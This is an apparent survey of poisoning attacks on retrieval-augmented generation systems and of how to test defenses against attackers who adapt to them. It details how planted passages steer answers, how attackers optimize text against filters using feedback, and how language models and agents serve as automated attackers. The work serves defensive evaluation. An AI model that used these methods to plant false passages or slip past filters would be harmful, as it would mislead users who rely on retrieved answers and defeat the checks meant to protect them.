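# Testing defenses for retrieval-augmented generation against attackers who adapt to them

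## How planted documents steer a retrieval-based answer, and what defenses look for

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, then has a large language model write an answer from the results. This lets the model use facts that are newer than its training data, or private to one organization, without retraining. Search engines with AI-written overviews, company chatbots and many AI agents use RAG. But anyone who can add a text to the collection can try to steer the answers, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page, hosting a website that a crawler picks up, or uploading a file to a company's internal store.

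Since 2024, researchers have published many such attacks and many defenses against them. The defenses are hard to judge because a filter may catch every planted document in a published test set and still miss those that an attacker writes after learning how the filter works.

### From the collection to the answer

An operator first gathers texts and cuts them into passages. For one experiment in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million 100-word passages. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.

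When a question arrives, the system embeds it as well and compares it with every passage. The component that does this is the retriever, and it returns the k passages with the highest scores, the top k. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as

R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) over all passages Dᵢ in D,

where q is the question, D the collection, E the encoder and σ a measure of similarity, usually the cosine or the dot product of the two vectors. In the last step the system puts the question and the k passages into one prompt, with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model generates the reply. The retriever scores relevance. Nothing in the basic pipeline checks whether a passage is true.

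Suppose a user asks what year the Halden Street Bridge opened, where the bridge and its dates are invented for this example. The correct answer is 1931. The retriever returns ten passages. Four give that year, and the other six cover the designer, the repairs and the traffic without giving an opening date. The model answers 1931. An attacker who wants it to answer 1947 adds a passage that gives that year. If the passage scores well enough, it enters the top ten and displaces the original passage that ranked tenth. Three such passages would displace three of the original ones.

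### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues describe two conditions that a planted passage must meet for the attack to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the passage for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when the passage is in its context. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) expresses these conditions as the probability that the planted passages appear in the top k and the probability that the model gives the target answer when they do. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

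The conditions can conflict. The retriever will almost certainly return a passage that merely repeats the question, but such a passage gives the model no information. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted passage from two parts, one for each condition, then tested each part alone. On Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of factual questions answered from Wikipedia, the retrieval part alone always reached the model but produced the target answer on only 3% of questions. With the misleading part alone, the retriever returned about half of the planted passages and the ASR was 69%. With both parts, the ASR was 97%.

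On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, the misleading part alone reached 100%. A false text on the right subject can be close enough to the question to be retrieved without the retrieval part, so a defense that only disrupts that part will not stop some attacks.

### PoisonedRAG, the standard case

Most later work uses *PoisonedRAG* as a point of comparison. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents it as the representative early attack, and Tran and colleagues used it as one of the seed papers for their literature search.

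Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer to each question and wrote short texts supporting it. The attacker planted five passages per question in collections of millions of passages. The retriever returned the top five, and Google's PaLM 2 model used them to answer the question.

| Dataset | Honest passages in the collection | Correct answers without attack | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
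|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO (web documents) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe only the attacker's access to the retriever. The black-box attacker cannot read the retriever's parameters or query it, and uses the target question as the retrieval part. The white-box attacker has the parameters and uses gradients to adjust the retrieval part until its embedding is closer to the question's. This adjustment took about 26 seconds per passage. Neither attacker can query the language model that answers the question or see the other documents in the collection.

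The extra access to the retriever helped the attack very little. It raised the share of planted passages that the retriever returned from 96% to 100% on NQ, but the ASR stayed level or fell. Zou and colleagues suspect that the gradient edits slightly garble the text, and that repeating the question also makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer. Keeping the retriever secret would therefore not have helped a defender.

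The attack also has little effect on other questions. In the black-box version, the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy would not notice the attack. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than the handful the attack needs.

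### What the success rate depends on

These figures come from a setting that favors the attacker, because the attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five. On NQ, about 96% of what the model read was the attacker's text. The technical report, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), found that even one planted passage among the five gave a black-box ASR of 48% on NQ. The ASR was 76% with two, 84% with three and 90% with four. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. With five planted passages among 50 on HotpotQA, the ASR was still 41%.

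An independent rerun by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, suggests why one planted passage can beat four honest ones. For most NQ questions, only one of the top five passages contained the correct answer when there was no attack. The others were on topic but didn't contain the answer. One planted passage in five may therefore compete with only one passage that contains the correct answer.

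Zhang and colleagues then added more passages that state correct answers to the collection. The black-box ASR of PoisonedRAG on NQ fell from 62% to 11% with a medium-sized addition and to 3% with a large one. The new passages crowded planted ones out of the top five and also contradicted those that remained. A variant of CorruptRAG, optimized to give each planted text as much weight as possible, helps separate these two effects. It lost about as many places in the top five but still had an ASR of 50% after the medium addition. What passages say, and how convincingly, therefore matters as well as how many there are. In the bridge example, the four passages that give 1931 matter most, because the six that give no date don't contradict 1947.

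The 62% is well below the original 97%. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2, and they attribute the gap to the change of model. All ten models they tested were vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so an ASR measured on one model is weak evidence about a system that runs another.

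Later attacks need fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, restricts the attacker to one per question. *InceptionRAG* (2026) plants two among ten retrieved passages, spreads the misleading signal across them, and reports high success even though the other eight are honest. A planted text can also carry an instruction to the model instead of a false fact. Zhang and colleagues found this cruder approach more successful than PoisonedRAG on NQ, with its black-box form succeeding 94% of the time.

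All these attackers know the question beforehand. In *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a realistic attacker would more often want to push a claim, such as "this product is worth buying", across many questions that nobody can list in advance. They found few attacks of that kind and almost no defenses tested against them.

### What defenses read

It is most useful to group defenses by the evidence they use. The main families work as follows in the bridge example, where one or more passages give the year as 1947.

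- Text filters examine each passage alone, for example for wording that a language model finds improbable, and would have to find something odd in the 1947 passage itself.
- Similarity filters compare the ten passages with each other and remove a tight group, on the theory that several texts written for one purpose will resemble each other.
- Agreement checks look for contradictions, either between the passages that give 1931 and those that give 1947, or between the passages and what the model remembers from training.
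- Internal-signal detectors measure the model while it answers, for example how much attention it pays to each passage, and flag a passage with unusual influence on the answer.
- Voting schemes have the model answer from separate passages or small groups of them and then combine the answers, so that a planted passage can corrupt only its own vote.

Each family of defenses assumes something about the attacker or the collection. Similarity filters have little to detect if the attacker plants a single passage. Agreement checks and votes need enough honest passages that state the right date. Choudhary and colleagues list three conditions for their attention-based filter: planted passages must be a minority of the retrieved set, the honest passages must agree on the answer, and at least two of them must support it. The bridge example meets all three when one planted passage joins four that give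 1931. A typical NQ question has only one correct passage in the top five, so it doesn't meet the third condition.

### Measuring a defense on the example

To measure ASR, a tester chooses a set of questions, picks a false answer for each, plants the passages and asks the system the questions. The attack on the bridge question succeeds if the system answers 1947. Zhang and colleagues excluded questions that the system answered with the chosen false answer even without an attack. Otherwise, the system's ordinary mistakes would inflate the ASR.

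The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the scoring rule. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. If the attacker's target is 1947, the reply "1931, although one source gives 1947" counts as a success. On NQ with GPT-4, human readers put the black-box ASR at 92%, compared with 97% under the automatic rule.

Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when nobody has planted anything, so it shows how much a defense harms normal use. If a filter regularly throws out the passages that give 1931, the system may stop answering the bridge question altogether, and its ASR will still be very low. ASR and accuracy under attack also need not add up to 100%. In the undefended NQ test of Zhang and colleagues, 62% of answers were the attacker's, 27% were correct, and 11% were neither.

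Filters are also measured by their miss rate, the share of planted passages they let through, and their false-positive rate, the share of honest passages they remove. Suppose two of the ten bridge passages are planted, and a filter removes one of them along with one honest passage. Its miss rate is one in two, or 50%, and its false-positive rate is one in eight, or 12.5%. A tester pools such counts over many questions. The miss rate cannot replace the ASR, because a planted passage that gets through may not change the answer.

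Most filters score each passage and remove those beyond a threshold. The threshold in use, together with its two error rates, is the filter's operating point. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate, so either rate alone can mislead. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran the first stage of TrustRAG, a similarity-based defense, on a collection of financial documents. It missed under 1% of the planted passages but also removed about two thirds of the honest ones.

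### Static attacks, and two meanings of "adaptive"

An attack is static if its designer did not take into account the defense it is tested against. PoisonedRAG is static toward every filter invented after it. This includes the white-box version, because knowing the retriever's parameters doesn't help an attacker evade a filter they never considered. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized with knowledge of the particular defense. Xu and colleagues found few defenses that had been tested against adaptive attacks. They name two notable exceptions, RobustRAG, which uses voting, and RAGShield, which cross-checks numerical claims between sources. They call results from static tests systematically optimistic.

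Researchers use the word "adaptive" for two rather different kinds of attack. In one, the attacker designs around a known weakness of the defense and never needs to run it. For example, if the bridge system runs a similarity filter, an attacker who knows this can write three passages that all assert 1947 but otherwise have little in common. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduces the similarity-based defense RAGDefender, counts attackers who vary their content in this way as adaptive. Kumar and Sahaym's edits to existing planted passages, such as padding them to the length of honest ones, are also of this kind because they require no gradients and no queries to the defense.

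The other kind of attacker optimizes on the defense's own output. They submit a draft, see whether it passed or what score it received, change some words and try again. Kumar and Sahaym ran this kind of attack against a filter they had trained themselves, using only its yes-or-no decisions and up to 500 queries per passage. On NQ, 97.7% of the planted passages got through. The test had only 40 questions, but a rate that high leaves little doubt that this filter fails against such an attack. Choudhary and colleagues likewise optimize planted passages to reduce the attention signal that their own filter measures.

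If a hand-designed attack beats a defense, the defense has failed, and testers don't need to optimize the attack further to show it. Surviving a hand-designed attack is much weaker evidence that the defense works, because the attack's designer may have guessed the wrong weakness. Surviving an optimized attack is stronger evidence, but only for attackers with no more queries or access than the one tested.

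An optimized attack is also specific to its target. Kumar and Sahaym passed the same optimized passages to other filters and described the results as a lower bound on what an attacker tuned to each filter would achieve. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that combined defenses substantially reduced its attack's success, and that adaptive attacks recovered part of that success in a matched reranker setting (a reranker re-sorts the retrieved passages). That result applies to the matched reranker and provides little evidence about the other defenses in the combination.

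However a passage was produced, editing it to evade the filter also changes its embedding, which can push it out of the retriever's top ten and keep it from influencing the answer. Kumar and Sahaym therefore count an evasion as successful only if the retriever still returns the edited passage, its false claim is intact, and the filter lets it through.

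## Designing the test: what adversarial-example research taught about adaptive attacks

The case for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defenses and published good results for them, but other researchers kept breaking them. Nicholas Carlini coauthored all four of the main studies documenting this, so the evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers, but the attacks are public and others can rerun them.

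### The record on image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. A detector only has to flag an altered image, which had seemed easier than classifying it correctly. Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and how it was trained, and one who has its parameters. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed against the unaware attacker, who used a strong general attack. Against attacks designed to evade them, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

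Defenses can do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. One detector, tested on handwritten digits, flagged 98.5% of the altered images when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

Defenders then began to test against optimizers, but some made a less obvious mistake by treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error. A defense can stop such an attack by making the gradient useless, for example with random noise or a processing step that has no derivative, without making the classifier harder to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*,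 found this effect in seven of nine defenses from one leading conference. They approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The remaining two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One of these kept 47% accuracy under attack, which was consistent with its designers' claims.

By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defenses and circumvented all of them. They reported on every defense they had selected, so the result omits no failures. Their attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to suit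 the new one, which can make it in effect a static attack.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that beat several combinations of weak detectors, and concludes that the combinations were not much stronger than the individual detectors. An operator who combines several RAG filters should therefore test them together.

### The same result with language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise on twelve defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hostile instructions. The defenses ranged from protective prompts and extra training to separate filter models. The original papers reported an ASR near zero for most of them. Attacks tailored to each defense raised the ASR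 above 90% for most, and to 71% for one of the filters.

None of the twelve defenses was designed to catch false facts in retrieved documents, so the percentages do not transfer to RAG filters, but the lesson about testing still applies. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They argue that no experiment can prove a defense robust, but that in a good one, researchers try as hard as possible to break the defense and fail.

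*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten prompt-injection defenses for AI agents on five models, using an automated attacker without access to the models' parameters. Static benchmarks often overstated how well the defenses worked, and many defenses were either insecure or made the agent much less useful.

### Why static tests overrate a defense

The defender has to commit first. An operator installs a filter, and the attacker then chooses what to write. If D is the defense and A is the set of all attacks possible with a given access and budget, the operator needs to know

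worst-case ASR of D = the maximum of ASR(a, D) over all attacks a in A.

A static test measures ASR(a, D) for a handful of attacks, usually ones older than D. Apart from sampling error, the highest result cannot exceed the true maximum, and it is likely to be far below it because the designer knew those attacks and built D to stop them. Adding more old attacks helps only if one of them exploits a weakness of D. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

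In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how well stored attacks transfer between models. They had language models attack other language models and saved the inputs from 62 successful attempts. The inputs succeeded in 67% of trials when replayed against the same model, but in only 12% against other models. A published set of planted passages also records attacks on an earlier system, so a new defense may look strong against it only because the system is different.

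### What a reliable detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. It studies detectors that either label an image or reject it. Such a detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr proves that a detector with this property can be turned into a classifier that has no option to reject and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

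The classifier handles an altered image x′ in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return the label it gives that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly.

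The search makes this classifier far too slow to use in practice, but it needs no more training data than the detector did, and researchers know of no way to gain this kind of robustness just by using more computing time. A claim of robust detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, one detector's reported robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The theorem doesn't prove such claims false, but later attacks did break many of these detectors.

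The result does not apply directly to RAG filters. The proof requires a true distance, one for which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring an adversarial patch, a sticker-like area of changed pixels, does not meet this requirement. Some measures for text do, such as the number of single-character edits between two passages. The proof also requires every altered version within ε to keep the original's correct label, but changing two digits of the year in an accurate passage about the Halden Street Bridge makes it false. An attacker can also write a passage from scratch, so there may be no original to measure from.

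It is still useful to ask what other abilities a RAG filter would need if the claim about it were true. Suppose a filter that checks each passage separately could catch every passage that gives 1947 as the year the bridge opened, however the passage is worded. The filter would already need to have the correct year, so an operator would hardly need retrieval to answer the question.

### Where the comparison with images fails

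*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to study than attacks on images. An image attack usually has a fixed limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. That limit lets researchers compare defenses and sometimes prove things about them. Attacks on language models rarely have such a limit. A planted passage can be any length and style, as long as the collection accepts it.

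Text also consists of discrete words, so an optimizer can't change a word slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Gradients therefore give much poorer guidance, and Rando and colleagues note that current optimizers tend to produce gibberish. A weak optimizer makes a defense look stronger than it is, much as useless gradients did for images.

Other differences make the attacker's job harder. An altered image goes straight to the classifier, but a planted passage must first outrank millions of others for the target question. The attacker may also not know which legitimate passages will be retrieved with the planted one. This matters most for defenses that compare passages, because whether they reject the planted passage depends on the rest of the top ten.

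Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier in a RAG test than in many tests of language models. Rando and colleagues point out that people often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, so even counting successful jailbreaks is difficult. Checking whether a system gave 1947 as the opening year is much easier, and Rando and colleagues recommend work on well-defined subproblems of this sort. The advantage disappears when an attacker wants to promote an opinion across many questions.

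### Stating the claim and the attacker

An evaluator should first write down a claim that a test could refute. "The filter stops poisoning" is too vague. A better claim for the bridge system would be that the ASR stays below 5% with up to three planted passages in the top ten and an attacker who knows the filter's design and can submit 500 drafts to it.

The claim should state the attacker's access to each component separately, because an attacker might have the parameters of a public retriever but no access to the filter. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: its parameters and gradients, its output scores, or only its final output. The same levels apply to a filter. The attacker may have a copy of it, may see the suspicion score it gives each draft, or may learn only whether a draft passed.

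Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the defense's design, because designs leak and operators cannot easily change them afterward. In one case that Nasr and colleagues tested, an attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense, and full knowledge raised this to 95%.

The attacker's budget includes planted passages, queries and computing time. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing, and argue that a defense is not secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat it in a day. An operator may have good reason to set a stricter limit on queries, since thousands of uploads from one account would attract attention, but the claim that the defense is secure then depends on someone noticing the uploads.

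Carlini and Wagner's three levels of knowledge also suggest an efficient order for the tests. The evaluator starts with a strong general attack that ignores the defense. If that succeeds, the defense has failed and testing can stop. Otherwise, the evaluator gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense. Testing an attacker with partial knowledge is worthwhile only if this second attack succeeds.

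### Writing the attack objective

Next, the evaluator identifies the signal that the defense reads, such as how improbable a passage's wording is or how closely the retrieved passages resemble each other. The attack then has to control that signal as well as change the answer. If P is the set of planted passages, the general objective is to minimize

L(P) = L_task(P) + λ · s(P).

The task loss L_task(P) is low when the retriever returns the passages and the model gives the attacker's answer. The detection statistic s(P) is high when the defense rates the passages as suspicious, and the weight λ sets how much s(P) counts. Choudhary and colleagues' attack on their own attention filter has this form.

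If λ is too small, the optimizer produces passages that would change the model's answer but don't pass the filter; if λ is too large, the passages pass the filter but no longer change the answer. The evaluator should try several values and keep the two terms on similar scales. Carlini and Wagner found that a poorly chosen loss function could make a detector look much more robust than it was.

Tramèr and colleagues add that the loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The simple sum above can violate this. Suppose the filter removes passages scoring over 0.8. Passages scoring 0.7 and 0.1 both get through, but the optimizer can still improve the sum by lowering the score, even if the passage becomes less convincing. Replacing s(P) with max(0, s(P) − 0.8) removes this incentive. The evaluator may aim slightly below the threshold to allow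 for noise.

An attacker who doesn't know the other retrieved passages can optimize for the average result over plausible ones. Athalye and colleagues attacked randomized defenses in a similar way, by optimizing the expected result over many random draws. For the bridge question, an evaluator can collect several plausible sets of honest passages, compute L(P) with each, and minimize the mean. The final test should then use honest passages that were not used in the optimization.

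For a defense with several parts, Tramèr and colleagues advise looking for the one or two that determine whether an attack succeeds. The attacker can often ignore the rest.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests hybrid retrieval as a defense for RAG. Hybrid retrieval combines a keyword score with embedding similarity. An attack that optimized only the embedding succeeded on 38% of 50 attempts against ordinary retrieval and on none against hybrid retrieval, so a test using only that attack would have made the defense look complete. When the attack optimized both scores together, it succeeded on 20–44% of attempts, depending on the configuration.

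The evaluator should first confirm that the attack works on the undefended system. In the same work, the attack failed in all 25 attempts under every retrieval setting on FEVER, a general fact-checking collection, so the test could not show whether hybrid retrieval helped there.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

After optimization, the evaluator applies Kumar and Sahaym's rule and counts an evasion only if the passage still contains the 1947 claim and the retriever still returns it. The evaluator should also read some of the successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

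The evaluator should compare answers to the same questions with and without the attack, and with and without the defense, because *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) found that defenses can themselves introduce answers containing the attacker's target.

If few attacks succeed, either the defense is good or the attacks were weak. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a weak attack on images. The table pairs each sign with a possible counterpart for RAG.

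| Warning sign with images | Counterpart in a RAG test |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | First drafts succeed more often than optimized passages |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Reading the retriever or filter makes the attacker less successful |
| Unlimited changes to the image don't give 100% success | The attacker fills the whole top ten and still often fails |
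| Random search finds attacks that the optimizer misses | Simple paraphrases pass the filter when optimized passages don't |
| A looser limit doesn't raise success | More planted passages or more queries don't raise the ASR |

PoisonedRAG shows the second sign, because its white-box attack did no better than its black-box attack. The white-box attack used gradients only to get its poisoned text retrieved, so a filter that stops it has not been tested against the strongest use of white-box access.

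In RAG, the third sign can appear even when the optimizer works. Despite ten planted passages, a model may give the true answer from its training, or it may decline to answer. The evaluator should find out which of these happened before concluding that the optimizer failed.

Raising the budget is the most useful of these checks. The evaluator doubles the number of queries twice and plots the attack success rate (ASR) at each budget. If the curve is still rising, the last value is only a lower bound on the ASR that a larger budget would reach. Jain and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds because of cost, while their attackers' success was still increasing.

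A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can also mean that the optimizer is stuck. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the five signs do not cover every case of obfuscated gradients. Finding one of them is a reason to improve the attack, but the attack may be weak even if the evaluator finds none.

### Searching with gradients

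Gradients are a natural choice when the evaluator has the parameters of the retriever and the filter. They work best on components that turn text directly into numbers, such as an encoder. *SilentRetrieval* uses gradients to optimize several words at once while keeping the passage fluent. The attack needs the retriever's parameters, and passages optimized against one retriever keep only part of their advantage against another.

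Gradients are less useful for optimizing the whole system. One standard method for attacking language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimize a suffix of about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that edit text directly. Many retrieval systems also merge several rankings, and no usable gradient passes through that step. Surviving a gradient attack alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defense works.

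### Learning from the running system

An attacker can instead plant a passage, ask the question and see what comes back. Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *RIPRAG*, automated this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Their attacker knows only that the target is a question-answering system with a document collection, and can add documents and ask questions. A small language model writes the planted passages and receives the reward

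R = λ · r_success + (1 − λ) · r_similarity.

The success reward is 1 if the system gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The similarity reward depends on how closely the passage matches the question and whether it contains the target answer. λ balances the two rewards. There is no need for a separate defense term, because if a filter removes the passage, the answer doesn't change and the writer loses the success reward.

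With one planted passage and a retriever that merged several rankings, Xi and colleagues' attack had success rates of 49–100% across four models and three datasets, compared with 15–59% for PoisonedRAG. They also tried just telling a language model whether its last attempt had worked and asking it to revise. Success rates were 33–73% on the three models they could test, so even crude feedback made a clear difference.

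In the preprint of the same work, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on systems with some protection: query rewriting, which rephrases the question before retrieval; HyDE, which searches with a hypothetical answer written by a model; and the voting scheme RobustRAG. Each cell gives the ASR with GLM4-9B and then with InternLM2.5-7B.

| Dataset | No defense | Query rewriting | HyDE | RobustRAG |
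|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 94%, 62% | 76%, 51% | 58%, 60% | 24%, 27% |
| HotpotQA | 100%, 86% | 94%, 78% | 78%, 78% | 29%, 36% |
| MS-MARCO | 87%, 58% | 59%, 42% | 41%, 33% | 19%, 14% |

RobustRAG did best by a wide margin, even though the attacker planted three passages against it and only one against each of the other defenses. RobustRAG's filtering threshold was also three, and Lv and colleagues note that an attack with fewer passages could never succeed. The 14–36% result therefore applies to attackers who reach the threshold and doesn't contradict the protection below it. Query rewriting and HyDE change what the retriever searches for but do not check the passages, so their weaker results are unsurprising. It is unclear from the preprint whether the writer was trained separately against each defense. If it wasn't, a fully adaptive attack could do better.

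Lv and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On NQ, with another model and a simpler retriever, the full method had an ASR of 72%. This fell to 48% without the success reward and to 9% without the similarity reward. An attacker that starts with poor passages almost never succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from yes-or-no feedback. When an attack of this kind fails, the evaluator should therefore check whether the attacker ever received a reward. Someone testing their own system can avoid the problem by giving the attacker the filter's score.

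The trained writer also began to include text addressed to the model, which is closer to prompt injection than to a false fact. If a defense is claimed to handle only false facts, the evaluator should count such passages separately.

Lv and colleagues estimate that training this kind of attack takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting text and querying the system. An outside attacker might struggle to hide this activity, but an evaluator who runs the test on a private copy of the system doesn't need to.

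### Using language models and agents as attackers

A general-purpose language model can also write the attack, read the system's response and try again, without further training. Jain and colleagues tested this with three leading models of early 2026, each attacking and defending in 21 scenarios. The ASR was 0–1% on the first attempt. After up to 15 attempts, it was 8% against Claude Opus 4.6, 10% against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

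Most of that gain seems to come from learning rather than repetition. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history succeeded in none. Sampling 500 passages independently is therefore a much weaker test of a RAG system than letting the attacker revise the same passage 500 times.

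The choice of attacker also matters. The three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they used three times as many attempts. The percentages do not predict how a RAG system would fare because the tasks involved no retrieval. The comparisons between attackers are still useful for designing a test.

Agents can also write the attack code themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break published defenses for image classifiers. In its first version, the best model broke 21% of these defenses. In the version published later that year, a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of a set of simpler defenses written as exercises. Success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on the published defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the exercises, but 13% and 30% of the published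 defenses. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these figures understate what agents can do now.

*Claudini* (2026) builds on that work by having agents invent general attack algorithms. The agents started with more than 30 existing methods and their results, then repeatedly proposed and tested changes. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, even though the agents had developed it on other models and a different task. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents without the earlier attacks did much worse. A RAG evaluator who uses an agent should therefore give it the published poisoning attacks and the defense's code.

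In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defense needed its own analysis. *Claudini* now proposes automated attack research as the minimum for evaluating a defense. The two positions are compatible if passing the automated attack is only the start of the evaluation. On a subset of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public contest collectively succeeded every time. Agents have become much stronger since that comparison, so the gap may have narrowed. Nasr and colleagues also advise designers to attack their own defenses by hand, since designers often know best where the weaknesses are.

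## Testing filters that judge each passage by its text: perplexity and word patterns

The most common score in text filters is perplexity, which measures how hard a language model finds it to predict the text.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. For a passage x of n tokens, the mean loss is

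L(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and the perplexity is exp(L(x)). A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The score depends on the model that computes it, so perplexities from different papers are not directly comparable.

Perplexity filters work well against text built by gradient search. The usual method, HotFlip, swaps tokens one at a time to bring a passage's embedding closer to the question's. It ignores whether a token fits the ones before it, so it tends to produce gibberish, as do other searches that edit token by token. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), the optimized "blocker" documents, which make a system refuse to answer, had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for honest documents. Kim, Kim and colleagues found in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) that a perplexity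 filter removed at least 99.6% of the passages planted by two gradient-based attacks and barely affected the ranking of relevant passages.

### Why fluent passages get through

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues also tested perplexity filtering and got a much worse result. They computed the perplexity of all the honest and planted texts in the collection. Any threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also removed a large share of the honest ones. They suspect the filter did poorly because GPT-4 wrote the misleading part of each passage, and the retrieval part of the black-box version is an ordinary question. The white-box version, which uses HotFlip, was only slightly easier to detect.

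Kim and colleagues' filter caught nearly all of their white-box PoisonedRAG passages, so the two results seem to conflict. They probably differ because the teams started the search differently. Kumar and Sahaym note that the original code starts by editing the target question, while Kim and colleagues started from 30 blank tokens. The original method probably leaves more normal text in place.

The PoisonedRAG test is hard to reproduce exactly because its stated scoring model, cl100k_base, is an OpenAI tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but assigns no probabilities. But later tests had similar results. Kumar and Sahaym's GPT-2 perplexity filter missed every PoisonedRAG passage on NQ. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 13 attacks and 7 defenses and found that detection-based defenses had a negligible effect on most types of attack.

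A better scoring model would not help much, as the bridge example shows. Suppose two 200-token passages about the Halden Street Bridge are identical except that one gives the true opening year, 1931, and the other gives 1947. Even if the model's loss is higher by 2 on the false year, the mean loss rises by only 0.01 and the perplexity by about 1%. The model also has no basis for assigning 1931 a higher probability unless it learned the date in training.

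### The averaging effect

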